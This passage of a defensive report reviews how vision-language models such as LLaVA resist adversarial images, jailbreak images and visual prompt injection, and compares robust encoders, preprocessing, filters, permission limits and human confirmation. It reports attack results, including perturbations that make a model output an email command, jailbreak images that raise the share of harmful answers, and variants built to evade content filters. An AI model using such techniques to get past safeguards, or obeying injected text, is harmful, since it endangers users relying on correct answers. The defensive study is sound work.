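| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 65.0 | 36.2 | 26.3 | 27.6 |

FARE prevents the original model's near-total collapse under attack, but an attack at 4/255 still removes more than half of the score. The more robust version also loses about 15 per cent of the average score on ordinary pictures and about a quarter of the score on questions about text, which is a serious drawback for an app that reads ingredient lists.

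The loss of accuracy can be much larger for unusual pictures, so a developer with specialised pictures can't rely on the averages. When Schlarmann and colleagues used the encoder alone to classify satellite photographs, accuracy fell from 62.6 per cent with CLIP to 18.3 per cent with FARE trained at 4/255.

FARE did better against attacks made on another model with the same encoder. Attack images made on OpenFlamingo reduced LLaVA's captioning score to 25.5 with the original CLIP, but LLaVA scored 108.8 on the same images with FARE. Attacks meant to make LLaVA output a chosen sentence, such as a command to send an email, succeeded in all 150 attempts on the original model and in none on the version with FARE trained at 4/255. The claim in the paper's abstract that such attacks are "no longer possible" is too strong for a test of six sentences and pixel changes of at most 4/255.

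### Jailbreak images and blind spots

Jailbreak images often use much larger changes than FARE sees in training. Schlarmann and colleagues made a separate image for each version of LLaVA and tried it with 40 harmful requests:

| Limit on the jailbreak image | Harmful answers, original CLIP | Harmful answers, FARE |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 12 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| 16/255 | 24 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
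| 32/255 | 28 of 40 | 16 of 40 |
| 64/255 | 36 of 40 | 23 of 40 |

The new encoder limited the effect of the adversarial image even at perturbations well above the 4/255 used in training, though less so at 64/255. It could not help with the 13 requests that LLaVA answered without an attack, because refusing them depends on the language model. Schlarmann and colleagues call the test preliminary and warn that a better attack might do more damage.

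FARE also can't be expected to fix CLIP's blind spots, because it trains its encoder to match the original encoder's vectors. If the original gives almond and plain biscuits nearly the same vector, a perfectly trained FARE encoder will too. Fixing a blind spot means changing the vectors, and the projector and language model may then need retraining. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) applies FARE's method to CLIP's text encoder, where it protects against altered characters in a prompt. For the same reason, it probably doesn't fix the confusion between "few" and "many".

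### Later encoders

*Securing Vision-Language Models with a Robust Encoder Against Jailbreak and Adversarial Attacks* (Hossain and Imteaj, 2024) presents Sim-CLIP+, a defense designed specifically against jailbreak images. During training, the same encoder processes an image and an altered version of it, and is adjusted to increase the cosine similarity of the two resulting vectors. Unlike FARE, the method doesn't train the encoder to copy a fixed original encoder.

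Hossain and Imteaj tested Sim-CLIP+ on two versions of LLaVA, using a jailbreak image whose pixel values were changed by at most 16/255. Sim-CLIP+ reduced the attack success rate from 28.0 to 15.0 per cent on one version and from 34.0 to 19.3 per cent on the other, compared with 18.3 and 24.0 per cent for FARE. But the test used only 25 requests, and the paper gives no success rate without an attack, so some of the successes may be requests that LLaVA would have answered anyway. The image was also optimised against MiniGPT-4, so the result doesn't show how well Sim-CLIP+ would resist an attacker who had its weights.

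A second attack, HADES, combines perturbations with harmful words and scenes in the picture. It succeeded 82 to 96 per cent of the time with the original CLIP and 64 to 74 per cent with Sim-CLIP+. The high success rate with Sim-CLIP+ is to be expected, because an encoder that works well will pass on readable words correctly.

Sim-CLIP+ reportedly causes almost no loss of accuracy, and one version of LLaVA improved from 57.3 to 60.3 per cent on ordinary questions when using it. Other robust encoders reduce accuracy, so this result needs independent confirmation.

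Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning (DAFT) adds captions to FARE's objective. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, keep the distance to the original vector as one part of the loss. The other part is

max(similarity to the closest wrong caption − similarity to the right caption + 0.2, 0)

If an altered picture has a similarity of 0.30 to its own caption and 0.25 to the closest wrong one, this part of the loss is 0.15. It reaches zero only when the similarity to the right caption is at least 0.2 higher.

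For a fair comparison, Wang and colleagues retrained FARE on the same pictures as DAFT and tested both encoders in LLaVA-1.5. They trained DAFT against attacks of size 4/255, so the attack in the last row is twice as large as those it was trained on.

| Attack limit | Captioning: CLIP | Captioning: FARE | Captioning: DAFT | Questions: CLIP | Questions: FARE | Questions: DAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
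| No attack | 102.4 | 82.7 | 80.8 | 55.3 | 48.1 | 47.5 |
| 2/255 | 5.9 | 39.2 | 41.5 | 2.5 | 29.0 | 30.1 |
| 4/255 | 3.1 | 30.6 | 32.7 | 0.4 | 23.6 | 24.5 |
| 8/255 | 1.4 | 18.8 | 20.6 | 0.0 | 15.2 | 16.6 |

DAFT beats FARE by about one or two points but loses slightly more performance on ordinary pictures. Its robustness declines gradually beyond the trained limit. At 8/255, it keeps a quarter of its captioning score and about a third of its question-answering score. Most of the protection evidently comes from the part of the training that DAFT shares with FARE, because training with captions alone gave a captioning score of only 30.1 at 2/255.

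Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) argue in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* that staying close to CLIP's vectors may itself limit these methods. They took encoders that other researchers had trained at web scale on altered pictures and captions, then trained LLaVA's projector and language model to work with them. Under strong attacks, this raised captioning scores by an average of 28 points and question-answering accuracy by 11.7 per cent, compared with encoders that developers can simply swap in.

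The order of training mattered. When Malik and colleagues trained LLaVA on altered pictures while it still had the ordinary CLIP encoder, the model did worse on both altered and unaltered pictures. The larger gains are therefore available mainly to whoever builds the base model, since a company with a finished chatbot would have to repeat much of its training to get them.

### Changing the picture before the model sees it

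A developer who can't replace the encoder can still alter incoming pictures to disrupt attacks. Chen, Ouyang and Wu (2026) explain in *SmoothShift* that this can work because an adversarial perturbation depends on exactly where the pixels fall within the squares the encoder divides the picture into. In LLaVA, these squares are 14 pixels wide. In one example, moving the attacked picture by three pixels restored LLaVA's correct answer, but moving it by 14 did not, because each pixel kept the same position within its new square.

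SmoothShift averages neighbouring pixels and then shifts, rotates or rescales the picture slightly. It needs no training and no extra run of the model. Chen and colleagues compared it with other treatments on LLaVA-1.5, again averaging two captioning and two question-answering tests:

| Treatment | No attack | Attack, limit 2/255 | Attack, limit 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.7 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
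| Fewer colour levels | 80.5 | 48.4 | 28.4 |
| F3 purification | 66.6 | 49.6 | 46.7 |
| SmoothShift | 79.0 | 73.5 | 70.1 |

SmoothShift's scores here, which look far better than FARE's, come from perturbations that the attacker computed on the undefended model, without accounting for the defence. The attack was also weaker than the one in the FARE study, which reduced undefended LLaVA to 1.0. Chen and colleagues report that SmoothShift still improves on the undefended model when the attacker accounts for the defence, but the table doesn't show scores for that case.

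Malik and colleagues also found that random changes to the picture restored much of an ordinary model's performance, in a test where the attacker had the model's weights but didn't know about the changes. An app can't count on keeping its image processing secret, especially if it uses a popular public tool. UltraBreak's jailbreak image was designed to keep working after shifting and resizing, and to vary smoothly between neighbouring pixels, so SmoothShift may be much less effective against it.

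Purification methods try to remove a perturbation and reconstruct the original picture. *Fighting Fire with Fire (F3)* (2025) criticises earlier methods for not taking account of the model they protect and for the computation they require. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, however, F3 itself lowered the score on ordinary pictures by 14 points. Zhang and colleagues tested attacks transferred from public encoders and found that JPEG compression cut the average success rate across eight models from 43.3 to 29.4 per cent. DiffPure, which adds noise and then removes it with an image generator, cut it to 25.8 per cent, but 54 per cent of attacks on OpenFlamingo still succeeded.

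### Filters and second opinions

Developers can also check the picture before the model receives it or the answer before the user does. An attack gets past both the model and such a filter with probability

P(model fails) × P(filter misses the attack, given that the model fails)

Suppose altered pictures mislead the chatbot 80 per cent of the time and a filter misses 10 per cent of them. If the two fail independently, 8 per cent of attacks succeed. But if the filter uses the same encoder and fails whenever the chatbot does, 80 per cent succeed, the same as with no filter. A low miss rate on ordinary forbidden pictures is little evidence that the filter avoids this shared failure. Nie and colleagues found that image moderation can fail in this way.

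An image can't directly mislead an output filter that reads only the chatbot's words. Such a filter may catch instructions for a crime, but it can't tell from the words alone whether "these biscuits contain no nuts" is true. Attackers can also target the filter, as the Multi-Faceted Attack does with added text. Similarly, a variant of FigStep designed to evade GPT-4V's filter for text in pictures succeeded about twice as often as the original.

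Some checks use the protected model itself. JailGuard changes an input in several ways and looks for large differences between the model's answers. In Hossain and Imteaj's tests, it lowered the jailbreak image's success rate from 28 to 21 per cent on one version of LLaVA and from 34 to 26 per cent on the other. JailGuard works only if the model refuses at least some of the changed inputs, and each extra answer takes computing time. AdaShield, which Ye and colleagues describe, adds a safety instruction to the prompt. This takes little computation but relies on the same model that the attack targets.

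A second model with a different encoder is a more independent check. The supermarket could have both models identify a packet and send disagreements to a person. Attack results from Mei and colleagues suggest that this would catch many perturbations computed on CLIP, since those attacks almost destroyed LLaVA's captions but barely affected Qwen-VL's. However, they did not test the comparison as a defence.

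The protection would be weaker against an attacker who knows about both models, since Schaeffer and colleagues' images could jailbreak eight models at once. Separately trained encoders also share some blind spots, so two models may give the same wrong answer. The models will also disagree about some ordinary photographs. If they disagree about 2 per cent of 10,000 photographs a day, staff will have 200 to check, probably with few or no attacks among them.

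A fair test of any of these defences needs an attack that is strong enough and adapted to the whole system, including the filter. Schlarmann and colleagues' targeted attack at 2/255 succeeded every time on undefended LLaVA after 10,000 rounds of changes, but only 59.3 per cent of the time after 500. A developer who stopped at 500 would have thought the undefended model was partly robust.

### Limiting what a wrong answer can do

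Application design can reduce the harm from errors that the measures above fail to prevent or detect. NVIDIA advises developers who process untrusted images to consider how the rest of the system would handle unexpected output, and to add safety controls as well as checks on inputs and outputs.

**Treating text in pictures as data** addresses visual prompt injection. For example, a model without tools could read a supplier's listing and fill in fixed fields for price, weight and nut content. A second model, which places orders, would see only those fields. A field that accepts only "yes", "no" or "unknown" can't carry an injected command.

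It can still contain a wrong "no". In the surgical study, false text that contained no command still misled Qwen2.5-VL. Machines may also need to obey some writing, such as a road worker's sign. None of the studies covered here tested this design, so the evidence that separation helps is indirect.

**Limiting permissions** addresses harmful actions, whether a perturbation, a sign or an ordinary mistake caused them. The supermarket's agent could fill a basket without being able to pay, or pay only up to a fixed sum. It can order biscuits without a terminal, which the AgentHijack attacks relied on. The design ensures this protection as long as software outside the model enforces the limits, rather than a line in the prompt telling the model not to spend more than £200. The agent could still take a wrong action that its permissions allow, such as ordering almond biscuits for £50.

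**Asking a person to confirm consequential actions** helps with that remaining case if they can see what is wrong. The attack on Gemini CLI succeeded partly because the program skipped this step. But a confirmation message written by the misled model may repeat the error, so the order screen should show the supplier's ingredient record and the picture as the model received it after resizing.

In Wu and colleagues' shopping agent, adding a reviewing model helped only when that model had accurate captions, so the source of its information matters. The software must also check that approval came from a person, which Claude for Chrome failed to do.

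**Independent sensors and fixed rules** can keep a machine from acting on a model's errors. A list of permitted commands blocks "eject", and a distance sensor can stop a car before it hits an obstacle that the model missed. The best evidence comes from a robot arm that compared its joint sensor readings with the camera image. It detected the attack patch in all 20 trials and completed the task 16 times, compared with 5 without the check. The test covered only one task and one kind of attack. Neither joint sensors nor a collision check would detect that a drone was following the wrong car.

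### After release

Tests before release miss rare failures, so the supermarket should keep checking its app after release. For each answer or action, the app could record the model version, the resized picture, the output and what the software did with it. Customers' photographs are private, so the records need strict access rules and an expiry date.

Random samples usually miss rare failures. If one answer in 10,000 is dangerously wrong, a sample of 500 has only about a 5 per cent chance of including one. Staff should therefore also review complaints, blocked actions, disagreements between models and any answers about allergies that were later corrected. A sudden rise in one of these after a model update would be a reason to return to the previous version, if the provider still offers it.

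When a failure comes from the base model, other companies that use the model probably have it too. The supermarket should tell the publisher, who can tell the developers of derived models. This is difficult for open models because the publisher may not know who downloaded them, and copies already published stay in use after a repair. A voluntary contact list would help, as would a public notice that developers can check against their inventories of models.

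A useful notice would name the affected files and versions, the faulty component, and a test that reveals the failure. It should also say whether the repaired encoder keeps the old vectors. If so, a developer who left the original encoder frozen can swap in the repaired one and repeat the tests. A developer who fine-tuned the encoder would lose that training by swapping, but Schlarmann and colleagues point out that FARE can be applied to the finished model's own encoder instead. Attackers read public notices too, so developers should hear first where possible, as Midjourney did before Tong and colleagues published their results.

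### Comparing the measures

The first three measures below require access to the model's weights or its encoder's vectors, so a company that uses a model through an API usually has to rely on the others.

| Measure | Failure it addresses | Access needed | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust encoder (FARE, DAFT) | Small perturbations, and jailbreak images in part | Encoder weights | Accuracy on ordinary pictures, especially those with text | Strong for LLaVA-type models with CLIP, little for newer encoders |
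| Safety fine-tuning | Compliance with harmful requests | Model weights and training data | Needless refusals if the data are crude | Good on known tests, poor against adapted jailbreak images |
| Backdoor detection | Planted triggers | Encoder's vectors | Many false alarms | Moderate, with little testing against informed attackers |
| Changing the picture | Perturbations that depend on exact pixels | Incoming pictures | Usually small, but large for some purifiers | Strong if the attacker doesn't know, limited otherwise |
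| Output filter | Openly harmful answers | Model's answers | Blocks some harmless answers | Mixed, and attackers adapt |
| Second model with a different encoder | Errors peculiar to one encoder | Queries to both models | Computing and staff time | Indirect |
| Text in pictures as data | Visual prompt injection | Application code | May discard useful instructions | Indirect |
| Permission limits | Harmful actions of any origin | Application code | A less capable agent | Follows from the design if enforced outside the model |
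| Confirmation by a person | Wrong actions within the permissions | Application code | Users' time and attention | Indirect, from one product and one agent study |
| Independent sensors and rules | Dangerous movements | Machine's hardware and controller | Extra equipment and needless stops | One physical task, plus reasoning |
| Monitoring and notification | Failures that earlier tests missed | Records and an inventory of components | Staff time and privacy safeguards | No controlled test |
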